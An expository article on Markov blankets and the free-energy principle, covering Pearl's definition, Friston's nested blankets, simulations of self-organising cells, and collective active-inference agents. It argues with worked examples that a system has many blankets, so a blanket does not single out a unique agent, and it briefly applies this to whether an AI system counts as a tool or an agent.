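# Nested and multiple Markov blankets, and whether an agent has a unique boundary

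## What a Markov blanket is and how it came to mark the edge of an agent

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside, once the blanket's own values are known. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 in his work on probabilistic networks. For a long time it was a tool of statistics and machine learning, where modellers use it to find the few variables that matter for predicting another. Since the early 2010s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have also used it in their free-energy principle, a general account of how anything that persists must behave. There, the blanket marks where a cell, a brain or an organism stops and the rest of the world begins.

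If a Markov blanket marks the edge of an agent, then where the agent ends has a mathematical answer. But cells, organs and whole animals all have blankets, and a group of animals may have one too, so critics hold that a blanket cannot single out *the* agent. Whether they are right depends on what Friston added to Pearl's definition and how the word "agent" came into it.

### Conditional independence and Pearl's definition

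Two thermometers hang in the same room. Their readings rise and fall together, so one reading helps to predict the other. Someone who already knows the temperature of the air gains nothing from the second thermometer, because the small error in one has nothing to do with the small error in the other. The readings are *conditionally independent* given the temperature. In general, A and B are conditionally independent given C when

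P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

which amounts to P(A | B, C) = P(A | C): for someone who knows C, learning B adds no information about A. Statisticians say that C *screens off* A from B.

Modellers draw the dependencies between variables as a directed graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a parent to a child when the child's probabilities depend directly on the parent's value. The arrows never form a loop. The graph and its probabilities make up a Bayesian network if each variable, given its parents, is independent of every variable that is not its descendant. For such networks, *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) states Pearl's definition in its general form, in which a set M is a Markov blanket of a target T if T is independent of all the remaining variables given M. The target's parents, its children and its children's other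 parents always form such a set.

The blanket includes the target's parents because any influence from further upstream has to pass through them. It also includes the target's children because they carry evidence about it, and someone who knows the children learns nothing more about the target from the grandchildren.

It is less obvious why a blanket must include the children's other parents. A car may fail to start because of a flat battery or an empty tank, and ordinarily the state of the battery is no evidence about the tank. But once the driver knows that the car will not start, finding the tank full makes a flat battery much more likely. Knowing a common effect makes previously independent causes dependent. Since a blanket includes the target's children, knowing the blanket would make the target depend on the children's other parents, so they must be included too. Liu and Liu give the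 rule behind this. Where arrows pass through a node or diverge from it, knowing the node blocks the path. Where two arrows meet head to head, the path is blocked only while the node and all its descendants are unknown.

A small network in Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, shows the result. It has seven nodes, and the target is node 5. Its parents are 2 and 3, its children are 6 and 7, and node 4 completes the blanket {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Only node 1 remains outside, and

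P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7) = P(5 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7)

so node 1 is useless for predicting node 5 to anyone who knows the other five. The paper's text describes node 4 as one of the "parents' children", which looks like a slip. The shared parent would already screen off a mere sibling of node 5, and node 4 is needed only if it is another parent of 6 or 7.

Many sets can qualify as blankets under this definition. Adding node 1 to the set above gives another blanket of node 5, though a trivial one because it leaves no nodes outside. Modellers usually want the *Markov boundary*, a blanket from which they cannot remove any variable without losing the independence. If every combination of values has positive probability, a given target has exactly one Markov boundary. Liu and Liu also extend the construction from one target to a set of targets. Under a somewhat weaker condition, the set's boundary is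 the union of its members' boundaries, minus the members themselves. This extension matters for living things because the inside of a cell consists of many variables.

However, the blanket is unique only once someone has chosen a list of variables and a target within it. The definition allows any target T, and it does not favour the contents of a cell over the contents of half a cell.

### Friston's four kinds of state

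In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) applied the same set of parents, children and children's parents to a physical system that changes over time. He expected to find blankets in nature because many forces act only over short distances. If two parts of a system are too far apart to influence each other directly, whatever lies between them has to carry the influence, and so forms a blanket. His main example is the surface of a cell. He argued that a candle flame has no blanket, because the pattern of which states influence which must change slowly compared with the states themselves, and the flow of gas destroys any such pattern at the flame's surface almost at once.

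Friston then split the blanket in two. *Sensory states* carry influence inward and *active states* carry it outward, which with the internal and external states makes four kinds. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write the rules as equations for how fast each kind of state changes. Each rate is a function of some of the states, plus random noise:

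| States | In a single cell | Rate of change depends on | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (η) | the surroundings | η, s, a | internal states |
| Sensory (s) | the cell membrane | η, s, a | internal states |
| Active (a) | filaments of the cell's skeleton | s, a, μ | external states |
| Internal (μ) | the contents of the cell | s, a, μ | external states |

External states therefore never directly affect internal or active states, and internal states never directly affect external or sensory states. Influence can still travel in a loop. The surroundings affect the membrane, the membrane affects the contents, the contents move the filaments, and the filaments push on the surroundings. Friston and colleagues explain the choice of four sets by saying that this is the smallest partition that allows one-way influences into and out of the blanket while keeping inside and outside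 conditionally independent.

Pearl's graphs have no loops, but Friston's partition is a loop by design, so the mathematics does not carry over automatically. Even when the equations of motion contain no direct influence between inside and outside, the two can be correlated at a given moment because of influences that crossed the blanket a little earlier. Friston and colleagues derive independence from the absence of direct influence in two ways. For states at a single moment, they need extra constraints on how the system circulates among its states. For whole histories, they need only that neither inside nor outside directly influences the other. The two histories are then independent, given the starting point and the entire history of the blanket.

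A further assumption is that the system keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states. Conditional independence is a property of a probability distribution, so if the distribution keeps changing, a blanket that exists now may disappear an instant later. Friston therefore assumed in 2013 that the system is *ergodic*, meaning that the share of time it spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there at a random moment. Human body temperature is a rough example, since it varies a little but returns to about 37 degrees. Allen and Friston (2016), in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, even equated being alive with revisiting characteristic states over time. The 2022 treatment either requires a steady-state distribution, which no longer changes over the period of interest, or works with the histories instead.

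Friston and his collaborators are fairly open about how much of this is definition rather than discovery. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) starts from the assumption that anything that exists must have internal states that can be separated statistically from external ones. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) calls the definition of a "thing" by its blanket stipulative. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) denies that the principle is a metaphysical statement about what things really are, and treats it as a way of modelling whatever fits the definition. The mathematics therefore shows what follows once something has been described as having a blanket, but it does not establish that organisms end at their blankets.

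### Variational free energy

According to the free energy principle, internal states behave as if they were inferring the external states. Internal states have no direct access to external ones, but the two are related because both interact with the blanket's sensory and active states. Each sensory state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over the external states that might have caused it. One can therefore pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding the distribution. Friston and his collaborators call this distribution a belief, and Ramstead and colleagues stress that the term means only a probability distribution, without the content that a belief has in everyday speech.

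Variational free energy measures how well such beliefs and the system's sensations fit together. In its simplest form it is

F = −ln p(s) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)]

The term −ln p(s) is the *surprise*, which is large when the sensory states are improbable under the *generative model*, a probability model of how external states produce sensory ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler *divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares q, the belief that the internal states encode, with the distribution over external states that Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. Friston's own papers define the surprise over the blanket and internal states together, but the formula has the same structure.

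Researchers work with a bound because computing the surprise itself requires adding up the probabilities of the sensations under every possible state of the world, which is not feasible for most models of any size. Statisticians were minimising free energy as a substitute well before Friston applied it to organisms.

Kirchhoff and colleagues assign the divergence term of the formula to perception and the surprise term to action. Changing the internal states alters the belief q and so can reduce only the divergence, while changing the active states alters what the system senses and so reduces the surprise.

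An invented lizard makes this concrete. Its model gives sun a probability of 0.8 and shade 0.2, and gives cold skin a probability of 0.1 in the sun and 0.9 in the shade. Cold skin then has an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a surprise of about 1.35. Suppose that the lizard's skin is cold while its internal states still encode an 0.8 probability of sun. Bayes' rule gives 0.31, the divergence is about 0.52, and free energy stands at roughly 1.9. Perception moves the encoded probability to 0.31 and removes the divergence, but the skin stays as cold as before and the surprise of 1.35 remains. Walking into the sun deals with that: warm skin has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30. (The division of labour is a little too tidy, since warm skin is also new evidence, and the belief has to catch up again.)

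The lizard's model favours warm skin because lizards are usually warm. Under the assumption about characteristic states, the probabilities in the generative model come from the distribution of states that the system keeps returning to, so a surprising state is one that such a system is seldom in. A system that stays within its usual range therefore keeps its surprise low on average, and one can describe it as gathering evidence for its own existence. This account of perception and action as two ways of lowering free energy is called *active inference*.

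This description has less content than its vocabulary suggests. In the exact version in the 2022 paper, the belief equals the Bayesian answer by definition, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprise. Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and concede that nobody could falsify it as a mathematical statement, much like the principle of least action in physics. A scientist makes falsifiable claims by committing to a particular generative model for a particular creature.

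### From a blanket to an agent

The 2013 paper already uses the word "agent" in its list of definitions, where sensory states are the agent's sensations, active states are the agent's action, and internal states are the states of the agent that cause the action. The proof doesn't depend on these labels and would work the same way with "system" in place of "agent".

Kirchhoff and colleagues wrote that one can think of any system with a blanket as a "rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'", because it looks as if it were optimising the evidence for its own existence. They saw that this description also fits two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam, where the beam is the blanket and each clock's motion predicts the other's, though hardly anyone would call a clock an agent on that account. They therefore reserved the term *autonomous* for systems that can choose among actions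 by their expected consequences. The 2022 paper adds another restriction, since its straightforward form applies only where the internal states and the active states each outnumber the sensory ones. So even the principle's defenders think a blanket is not quite enough for agency in any demanding sense, but they still use it to test where a candidate agent begins and ends.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) describe how a tool for statistical inference came to be used to mark the physical boundary between an agent and its environment, and they argue that the mathematics alone does not justify the change. They report that researchers have used blankets to argue about the limits of the mind and of living systems, the links between minds and societies, and whether the Earth's climate system regulates itself like an organism. A boundary for the mind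 and a boundary for the planet can hardly both be *the* boundary of the agent to which a particular neuron belongs. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this, since they hold that any autonomous agent consists of many blankets, some inside others.

Whether blankets yield one boundary or many matters whenever something depends on who or what acted. Suppose that having a blanket is enough to make something an agent, at least a rudimentary one. If each region of the world sat inside exactly one blanket, we could count the agents in a room and assign each action to one of them. But if the same neuron sits inside dozens of blankets, then either the room contains many overlapping agents, or something other than the blanket determines which blankets mark agents.

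The claim that an AI system is a tool rather than an agent runs into the same difficulty. A tool is ordinarily part of what somebody else does, so the claim assumes a boundary around the system. If the boundary encloses only a language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, it contains little more than a rule for turning text into text, and "tool" seems apt. A wider boundary also includes the harness, the software that supplies the model with text, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The system then has internal states that change from one step to the next, and outputs that alter files and accounts. A still wider boundary includes the person at the keyboard, whose purposes may be driving the whole system.

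It is not obvious that each of these lines is a Markov blanket. If only one is, and blankets mark agents, then there is at least a single system that we can ask whether to call a "tool". If several are, a developer could be right that the weights are a tool, and a critic could also be right that the weights and harness together are an agent. A law that assigns liability by either word would then have to specify which system it covers.

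## How blankets form around systems that already have blankets

Several boundaries can be Markov blankets at once, partly because the definition doesn't limit how big a variable can be. A node in a graph can stand for the voltage across one patch of membrane or for an entire cell. A modeller can therefore treat each cell in a tissue, including its membrane, as one variable and look for cells that screen off others. If a layer of cells screens off the cells beneath it from everything else, that layer is also a blanket, and each cell still has its own smaller blanket. The modeller can then treat the layer and the cells it encloses as one variable and look for blankets at a larger scale.

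Friston describes this nesting from the top down in his 2019 monograph. Someone who wants to predict the motion of a solar system needs only the position, velocity and radiation of each body, and can ignore what happens beneath the surfaces. At finer scales, the variables are the weather and geography of one planet, then the daily flow of commuters in a city, then the individual commuters, their neurons, and so on. Friston thinks this regress removes the need to say what things are ultimately made of, because the states of any thing are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things. He also infers that no scale is privileged except the one that "matters" for the thing in question, which is a large exception for anyone who wants to know where an agent ends.

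### Grouping and reduction

Friston turns the idea into a calculation with two operators, a grouping operator G and a reduction operator R. The input is the *Jacobian*, a table of how strongly each state affects the rate of change of every other state. A zero in the table means that one state has no direct influence on another. The method needs many zeros, because a system in which every state directly affects every other has no blankets.

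G works through the table in this order:

1. Find the state with the densest connections, and gather the states most strongly coupled to it. These are the internal states of a "particle", Friston's word for internal states together with their blanket.
2. Read their blanket off the table in the same way as from one of Pearl's graphs.
3. Set this particle aside and repeat with the remaining states, until every state belongs to some particle.

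Towards the end, usually no candidates for internal states are left, because every unassigned state borders on a particle found earlier. These remaining states become particles that have sensory or active states but no internal states.

R then simplifies each particle. For any state of the blanket there is an expected state of the inside, so the blanket already accounts for the average effect of the internal states. Friston drops them and treats their departures from the average as noise. Only the blanket remains, and R looks for combinations of blanket states that change slowly. Take a blanket with just two states, x and y, that obey

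dx/dt = −3x + 2y

dy/dt = 2x − 3y

Adding the equations shows that the sum x + y decays at a rate of 1, and subtracting them shows that the difference x − y decays at a rate of 5. One unit of time after a disturbance, about 37 per cent of the sum is left and less than 1 per cent of the difference. R keeps the sum as a single variable for the next scale and adds the difference to the noise. G can then group the new variables in the same way as the old ones. (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, describe the same two operators but have R drop the internal states, a step that Friston assigns to G. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

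This also explains why larger scales are slower, since each round of R removes the fastest patterns. The two original patterns decay at an average rate of 3, and the one that survives decays at a rate of 1. The slowness therefore comes from the procedure, and Friston does not derive it from the mere existence of blankets. Treating the discarded patterns as noise also requires the empirical assumption that they are much faster than the ones R keeps. The chemistry inside a cell is plausibly much faster than the growth of an organ, but it is less clear that the members of a committee think much faster than the committee decides.

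Friston applied both operators to a simulated soup of 128 macromolecules. Seven numbers describe the chemistry, position and velocity of each molecule, giving 896 states in total. G first assigned these states to 128 particles, one for each molecule. The next round produced 18 particles, only five of which had internal states, and the round after that produced two, only one of which had any. Friston suggests thinking of the 18 as cells, and of the final level as an organelle or a colony of bacteria. However, he had fixed in advance how many internal states each particle would get: one at the first level, four at the second and one at the third. He says that any given system can be divided into particles in many ways, and that his procedure is one of them. Different settings might well yield a different hierarchy of blankets in the same soup.

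### Sixteen cells that arrange themselves in layers

G finds blankets in a system whose dynamics already exist. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) studied how parts that have their own blankets might assemble a larger one. They simulated sixteen cells on a flat surface. Each cell could move and secrete three chemical signals. Its sensors registered its own secretions and those of the other fifteen cells, and there was no other environment.

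The signals weaken with distance. Cell i receives

sᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|) × yⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other cells, x is a cell's position and y stands for the signals it secretes. A signal therefore arrives at 37 per cent of its strength from a distance of 1, and at 5 per cent from a distance of 3. The sensors add almost no noise.

No cell has a settled role at the start. All sixteen have the same generative model, in which a cell must be internal, active or sensory. Each role comes with a signal to secrete and a prediction about which signals will arrive from other cells:

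| Role of the cell | Signal it secretes | Internal signal arrives | Active signal arrives | Sensory signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | internal | yes | yes | no |
| Active | active | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensory | sensory | no | yes | yes |

The table keeps only internal and sensory cells apart. Active cells may exchange signals with everyone.

Each cell's internal states encode a probability for each role. Free energy in this model is essentially the squared difference between the signals these probabilities predict and the signals that arrive. A cell can lower it by changing its probabilities, its secretions or its position. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a cell receives 0.2 of the internal signal and 0.9 of each of the others. The internal role predicts 1, 1 and 0, which gives a squared error of 1.46. The active role predicts 1, 1 and 1, which gives 0.66, and the sensory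 role predicts 0, 1 and 1, which gives 0.06. The probabilities shift towards the sensory role and the cell secretes more of the sensory signal, which changes the signals its neighbours have to fit. Palacios and colleagues compare this to a folding protein, which also looks as if it were trying to minimise its energy.

In the run that Palacios and colleagues report, the cells settled into concentric layers, with one internal cell in the middle, a ring of active cells around it, and sensory cells at the outer edge. The generative model did not specify this layout or the number of cells in each role. Removing the target shape was real progress, because in the earlier work they built on, every cell had a model of that shape and of the places within it.

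The roles still came from the modellers. Every cell began with the prior belief that it plays one of three roles in a larger blanket, and the table of signals describes which cells may influence which others in such a blanket. The priors and the table did much to produce the final arrangement, though they did not specify it. Palacios and colleagues describe the priors as "carefully crafted", and they deny that hierarchy emerges in every coupled system, or even in every ensemble that minimises free energy. They assume that natural selection encoded suitable priors in the genes, which is plausible for the cells of one body. They also extend the account to cultures and cities, but the assumption gives little reason to expect the same of a crowd or a market.

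The group also had no external states, as Palacios and colleagues note, so the sensory cells at its edge could sense only other cells. The simulation therefore produced the layers of a blanket with no external states for it to screen off. The only independence was between the internal and the sensory cells, and Palacios and colleagues infer it from the layout and the short reach of the signals rather than testing for it statistically. This independence can only be approximate, because the signals decay exponentially and never quite reach zero.

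Swapping "internal" and "sensory" throughout the table also leaves it unchanged. On the equations as printed, a sensory cell in the middle with internal cells around the edge would fit the priors equally well. So the cells' priors describe a blanket but don't determine which side of it is the inside.

It is hard to tell how robust the layers are. Palacios and colleagues report that random variation in the starting positions and states made no difference, but they later write that the outcome depends sensitively on initial conditions. Probably only large variations change the outcome. The simulation covers only the final stage of assembly, and cells that start too far from the final arrangement may never form a bounded group. Small changes to the priors do matter. For example, if the signals fade at a different rate, the group can end up with more than one internal cell.

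### Sixteen ensembles of sixteen cells

Palacios and colleagues then repeated the exercise one level up, with sixteen ensembles of sixteen cells, or 256 cells. Each cell now had two sets of probabilities, one for its role within its own ensemble and one for that ensemble's role within the whole. The same table of signals applied at both levels. To save computing time, they simulated individual cells in only one ensemble and represented the other 240 cells only as averages, assuming that the other fifteen ensembles behaved, on average, in the same way.

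The two levels affect each other through the signals. The signal that the simulated ensemble sends to the others is the mean of what its cells secrete at the larger scale:

y(ensemble) = (1/16) × Σ y(cell)

In the other direction, all sixteen cells receive the same combined signal from the remaining ensembles.

The cells settled into their local roles almost at once, with differences visible after the first time step. Their roles at the larger scale took much longer to settle, and some cells remained uncertain until the last step. The simulated ensemble became active, with all its cells converging on that role. The sixteen ensembles formed the same layers as the sixteen cells had, with active ensembles between the internal and sensory ones, and free energy fell in the process.

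The difference in speed is somewhat better evidence than Friston's reduction that dynamics are slower at larger scales, because no operator had first removed the fast patterns from the simulated cells. The agreement within the ensemble is less impressive because its cells had identical models and received identical signals about the larger scale, so lasting disagreement would have been surprising.

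More importantly for the question of boundaries, the modellers decided which cells belonged to which ensemble. The ensembles had to find their roles, but the boundaries between them were an input to the simulation.

Whether the units share a generative model also matters. In their paper on neural representation, Ramstead and colleagues state that when they do, the free-energy minimum of each cell coincides with the minimum of the ensemble, so a cell's free energy never conflicts with the group's. People in a firm have different models of their surroundings and of one another, so this guarantee does not apply to them. They might still form a larger blanket, but the argument from a shared model would not explain why.

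Palacios and colleagues also conclude that no level of the hierarchy offers a privileged point of view, because every level is large-scale for the level below and small-scale for the level above. They add that a blanket at one scale presupposes a slowly changing context at the scale above, which strictly speaking leads to an infinite regress. In practice, a modeller stops at some scale and assumes that the surroundings stay fixed.

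Even so, they do not think that every collection of cells is a unit. On their account, a multicellular organism differs from a cell culture because a blanket has emerged around the whole organism. This test could show that a group is a unit, but not that it is more of a unit than its members. They also propose experiments that prevent the larger blankets from forming and compare the free energy with and without them. The results would help show whether the hierarchy does anything for the cells that the smaller blankets do not.

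### When several agents make up a larger one

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) sets out conditions under which a group of active-inference agents that acts on a world outside itself forms a collective active-inference agent. The idea appeals to de Vries, an engineer, because a designer could then build large systems out of small agents without needing a new kind of computation at each level.

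He divides the states around each member into those that face outward, to the world beyond the group, and those that face inward, to the other members. His example is a team of football-playing robots. A robot's view of the ball is an outward-facing sensory state, and its view of a teammate's gesture is an inward-facing one. Kicking is an outward-facing active state, and signalling for the ball is an inward-facing one. The states of the team are then as follows:

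| States of the team | What they consist of |
|---|---|
| Sensory | the members' outward-facing sensory states |
| Active | the members' outward-facing active states |
| Internal | the members' internal states, all their inward-facing sensory and active states, and the parts of the environment through which they affect one another |
| External | the rest of the environment |

The players' outward-facing states become the team's blanket, and everything that passes between teammates becomes internal to the team. A sensor that watches a teammate is therefore part of both the player's blanket and the team's interior. This is consistent because "blanket" and "internal" are relative to a particular division of the states.

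De Vries requires that members influence one another only through their blankets and the environment between them. For example, one player's intention to pass leads to a signal that changes the space the two players share. The other player's internal states change only after that player's sensors register the signal. De Vries also requires the processes inside each member to be faster than the coupling between members, so that averages can replace the details, as in Friston's reduction. The group as a whole must also have a steady state. Under these conditions, the group's internal and active states obey the same kind of equation as those of a single agent, and one can describe the group as lowering its own free energy. He adds that random fluctuations inside the members tend to cancel out, so larger agents should respond more predictably to what they sense.

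The requirement about influence between members does not seem sufficient as stated. De Vries says it ensures that the outward-facing states screen off the team's interior from the outside. But his list of shared, inward-facing states includes the passing lanes between players, and an opponent can close a lane by stepping into it. The opponent is external to the team and the lane is internal, so the outside has affected the inside without going through the blanket. The conditions could be repaired by requiring that the environment never directly affect the space between members, but this would rule out most real teams. The passing lanes could instead be counted as external, which would move the team's boundary. De Vries calls the football team a schematic application of his conditions rather than a formal derivation, so he does not claim to have shown that any actual team meets them.

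The conditions also don't require a common purpose. Players on opposing sides influence one another through their sensors, their actions and the pitch, just as teammates do. If one team satisfies the conditions, both teams together seem to satisfy them too, with the stadium as their environment, yet few people would call the two teams a single agent. The conditions don't restrict what the members are made of either, so one could apply them to a person who works with an AI system.

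### Finding out what a group's model is

If a group has a Markov blanket and the free-energy principle is right, the group has its own generative model. Modellers who simulate a group write the members' models, but nobody writes the group's model, and it is not obvious from the members' models.

*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins and colleagues, 2022) works out the relationship mathematically for one special case. A spin glass is a physics model of many small magnets that push and pull on one another in conflicting ways. Heins and colleagues designed active-inference agents whose collective behaviour is equivalent to drawing samples from the long-run distribution of such a system. The group thus performs the same kind of statistical inference as a Boltzmann machine (a network of randomly switching units). They call this equivalence "very fragile" because simple changes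 to the agents' models or interactions destroy it.

The fragility is evidence that inference by the members does not automatically produce a recognisable inference by the group. It does not refute the free-energy principle, which implies only that *some* generative model will fit whatever persists behind a blanket.

Research on animal groups has mostly avoided the problem. According to *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026), even recent attempts to treat a flock as an emergent agent rely on statistical signs of joint computation and do not identify a generative model for the flock. The paper instead starts by constructing a model for a whole school of fish. It derives from this model a belief about how darkness varies nearby, and hypothesizes that the school's collective dynamics carry out the inference.

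Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, propose a more general method, which is to study the group as a psychologist would an experimental subject. They record what the group observes and does, then estimate which generative model best explains the record. Their group faces a three-armed bandit, a standard task in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of three options and wins or loses with some probability. They use the same type of model for the members and the group, which lets them compare the two directly and check the method against relationships they expected in advance. Even in this simple setting, they find the relationship between the members' models and the group's "non-trivial".

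For the method to work, the group must have clearly definable observations and actions at each step, the modellers need at least one plausible type of model to fit, and the behaviour must be informative enough to tell different models or settings apart. Waade and colleagues met the first requirement by placing the agents in a fixed blanket structure from the start. They think the method could also work for blankets that emerge by themselves, but a modeller would still have to locate the blanket before fitting anything. A good fit would then show that an active-inference model describes the group inside that boundary well, but not that the boundary was the right one to draw.

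Forming a group with its own blanket would not make the members any less agents. The individuals in Waade and colleagues' simulation are active-inference agents because the modellers built them that way, and the group they form is an agent by the same definition. If asked which agent chose the winning arm, we could correctly name either the group or the members whose choices produced the group's choice. The existence of both blankets is no reason to prefer either answer.

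## Why one system has many blankets even at a single scale

Describing everything at one scale, such as only cells or only people, avoids the choice between a group and its members, but the system still has many blankets. Once someone has chosen the internal states, the smallest blanket is nearly always unique, but different choices of internal states give different blankets. People who discuss blankets often fail to separate these two points, which makes it look as if a unique blanket implies a unique agent.

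### One boundary for each choice of internal states

In one example, seven variables, X1 to X7, form a chain. Each has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each variable after the first equals 0.8 times the one before it, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Neighbours therefore have a correlation of 0.8, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, so X4 and X7, which are three steps apart, have a correlation of 0.8³ = 0.512.

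The *partial correlation* of A and B given C measures how much correlation remains for someone who already knows C:

ρ(A, B | C) = [ρ(A, B) − ρ(A, C) × ρ(B, C)] / √[(1 − ρ(A, C)²) × (1 − ρ(B, C)²)]

These variables are jointly Gaussian, so a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. For X4 and X7 given X5, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.512 − 0.8 × 0.64 = 0, so X5 screens off X4 from X7. X5 also screens off X4 from X6, and X3 screens it off from X1 and X2. Given both X3 and X5, the other four variables provide no further information about X4, so {X3, X5} is a Markov blanket of X4. It is also a Markov boundary, because dropping either variable would leave X4 dependent on the variables on that side of the chain.

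X4 has other blankets. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, prove that adding variables to a blanket always gives another blanket. Each of the remaining four variables can be in or out, so X4 has 2⁴ = 16 blankets in this chain. But it has only one boundary, and the reason is a rule called the *intersection property*. With ⟂ for "is independent of" and T for the target, the rule is

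if T ⟂ A | (B, C) and T ⟂ B | (A, C), then T ⟂ (A, B) | C

Under the intersection property, if A adds no information about a target variable once B and C are known, and B adds none once A and C are known, then A and B together add none once C is known. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) states the property for sets of variables as well as single ones, and notes that it guarantees a unique Markov boundary.

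To prove that the boundary is unique, suppose T had two different boundaries, M and N. Let C be the variables they share, A the ones only in M, and B the ones only in N. Since M is a blanket, B gives no further information about T once A and C are known. Since N is a blanket, A gives no further information once B and C are known. By the intersection property, A and B together give no further information once C is known. The variables outside M and N already gave none once A, B and C were known, so C is itself a blanket. But C is smaller than M, and a boundary by definition contains no smaller blanket, so M and N cannot differ.

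The intersection property does not hold for every probability distribution. The simplest condition that ensures it, used by Liu and Liu, is that the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that no combination of values is impossible. The chain satisfies this condition because Gaussian noise can take any value. Boege points out that the condition is stronger than necessary, so some distributions with impossible combinations still have unique boundaries.

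### When two boundaries fit the same inside

Uniqueness can fail when two variables carry exactly the same information about the target. Suppose the chain's variables are temperatures in Celsius and a modeller adds an eighth, X3 in Fahrenheit. X4 then has two boundaries, one with each version of X3. A distribution with such a copy cannot be strictly positive, because the two readings never represent different temperatures. Boege shows that with three yes-or-no variables, the intersection property can fail only if two of them always have the same value or always have opposite values.

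The redundancy can be harder to see when variables can take more values. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) describes variables that always add up to a fixed total, such as four shares of a budget. If the target depends on the sum of the first two shares, it depends equally on the sum of the last two, because either sum determines the other. Each pair is therefore a boundary. But even multiplying the second share by 0.999 in the target's equation leaves the first pair as the only boundary, apart from trivial ones that include all but one of the shares.

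Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives an example with neither copies nor fixed totals. A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3. X is close to 10 when B is positive and close to 0 when B is negative. Since X depends only on the sign of B, and A always has the same sign, knowing either A or B makes the other useless for predicting X. Each is therefore a boundary of X by itself, although neither determines the other's exact value. Peters proves that, when the density is continuous, this can happen only if the possible pairs of values fall into separate islands that share no value of A or of B. Either variable is then enough to determine which island the pair is on, and some targets depend only on that.

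In a noisy physical system, such exact ties should be rare. Wang and Wang prove that adding a little independent noise to every variable outside one of the boundaries makes that boundary the only one. But this works for any of the boundaries, so which one remains can depend on a tiny difference in where the noise falls. They also show that near a tie, the standard measures of how strongly one variable affects another can jump when the distribution changes slightly.

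Near-ties matter in practice because limited data cannot distinguish them from exact ties. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* studies sets of genes that predict a trait as well as possible without containing any redundant gene, and proves that these sets are the Markov boundaries of the trait. In breast cancer research, several different sets of genes predict survival almost equally well. Wang and Wang treat each set as a boundary, which goes a little too far because the sets are not exactly tied, but nobody could tell the difference with a few hundred patients. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) finds that, under a geometric counterpart of conditional independence, the intersection property rarely holds for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in machine learning.

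The same internal states can in principle have two boundaries. This happens when other variables carry redundant information, and it would at most make it unclear which of several equivalent variables belong to the edge of a cell. It does not explain why cells, organs and animals all have blankets.

### Twenty-four blankets in a chain of seven

The intersection property guarantees one boundary *per target*. A modeller who wants a different boundary has only to choose different internal states. The chain has 28 unbroken stretches, from single variables up to all seven, and the Markov boundary of a stretch consists of the variables next to its ends. Some of them are:

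| Internal states | Markov boundary | External states |
|---|---|---|
| X4 | X3, X5 | X1, X2, X6, X7 |
| X3, X4 | X2, X5 | X1, X6, X7 |
| X4, X5 | X3, X6 | X1, X2, X7 |
| X3, X4, X5 | X2, X6 | X1, X7 |
| X1, X2, X3 | X4 | X5, X6, X7 |
| X5, X6, X7 | X4 | X1, X2, X3 |

Of the 28 stretches, 24 satisfy the definition because they leave both a blanket and an outside. Every variable in these 24 has the same size. Of the other four, the whole chain leaves neither, while X1–X6, X2–X7 and X2–X6 each leave a blanket but no outside, because the blanket takes up the rest of the chain.

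Some of these choices are nested. X4 lies inside X4–X5, which lies inside X3–X5. Others only overlap. X3–X4 and X4–X5 share X4, but neither contains the other. This makes the problem worse than the nesting of cells in organs, because overlapping blankets cannot all be levels of a single hierarchy. Over the 24 stretches, X4 is internal twelve times, part of the blanket six times and external six times. If every blanket marked an agent, X4 would be inside twelve agents at one scale.

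The internal states can also be scattered along the chain. For example, X2 and X6 together have the boundary {X1, X3, X5, X7}, with only X4 outside. Allowing scattered sets raises the count to 70 of the 127 possible choices. The links in this chain are equally strong, but all 24 unbroken stretches would keep their blankets at any nonzero link strengths. A real organism has strong connections inside and weak ones across its surface, which may be a good reason to prefer one blanket, but the others would still exist.

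Choosing a blanket does not determine which side of it is the inside. {X3, X5} is the boundary of X4, and it is also the boundary of {X1, X2, X6, X7}, for which X4 is the outside. Conditional independence is symmetric, so it gives no reason to call one side the agent and the other the environment. The correlations also do not determine which blanket states are sensory and which are active. A chain generated from X7 down to X1 would have the same correlations, but X4's parent and child would be swapped. Friston's equations of motion specify the direction of influence across a given blanket, but a modeller still has to choose the blanket.

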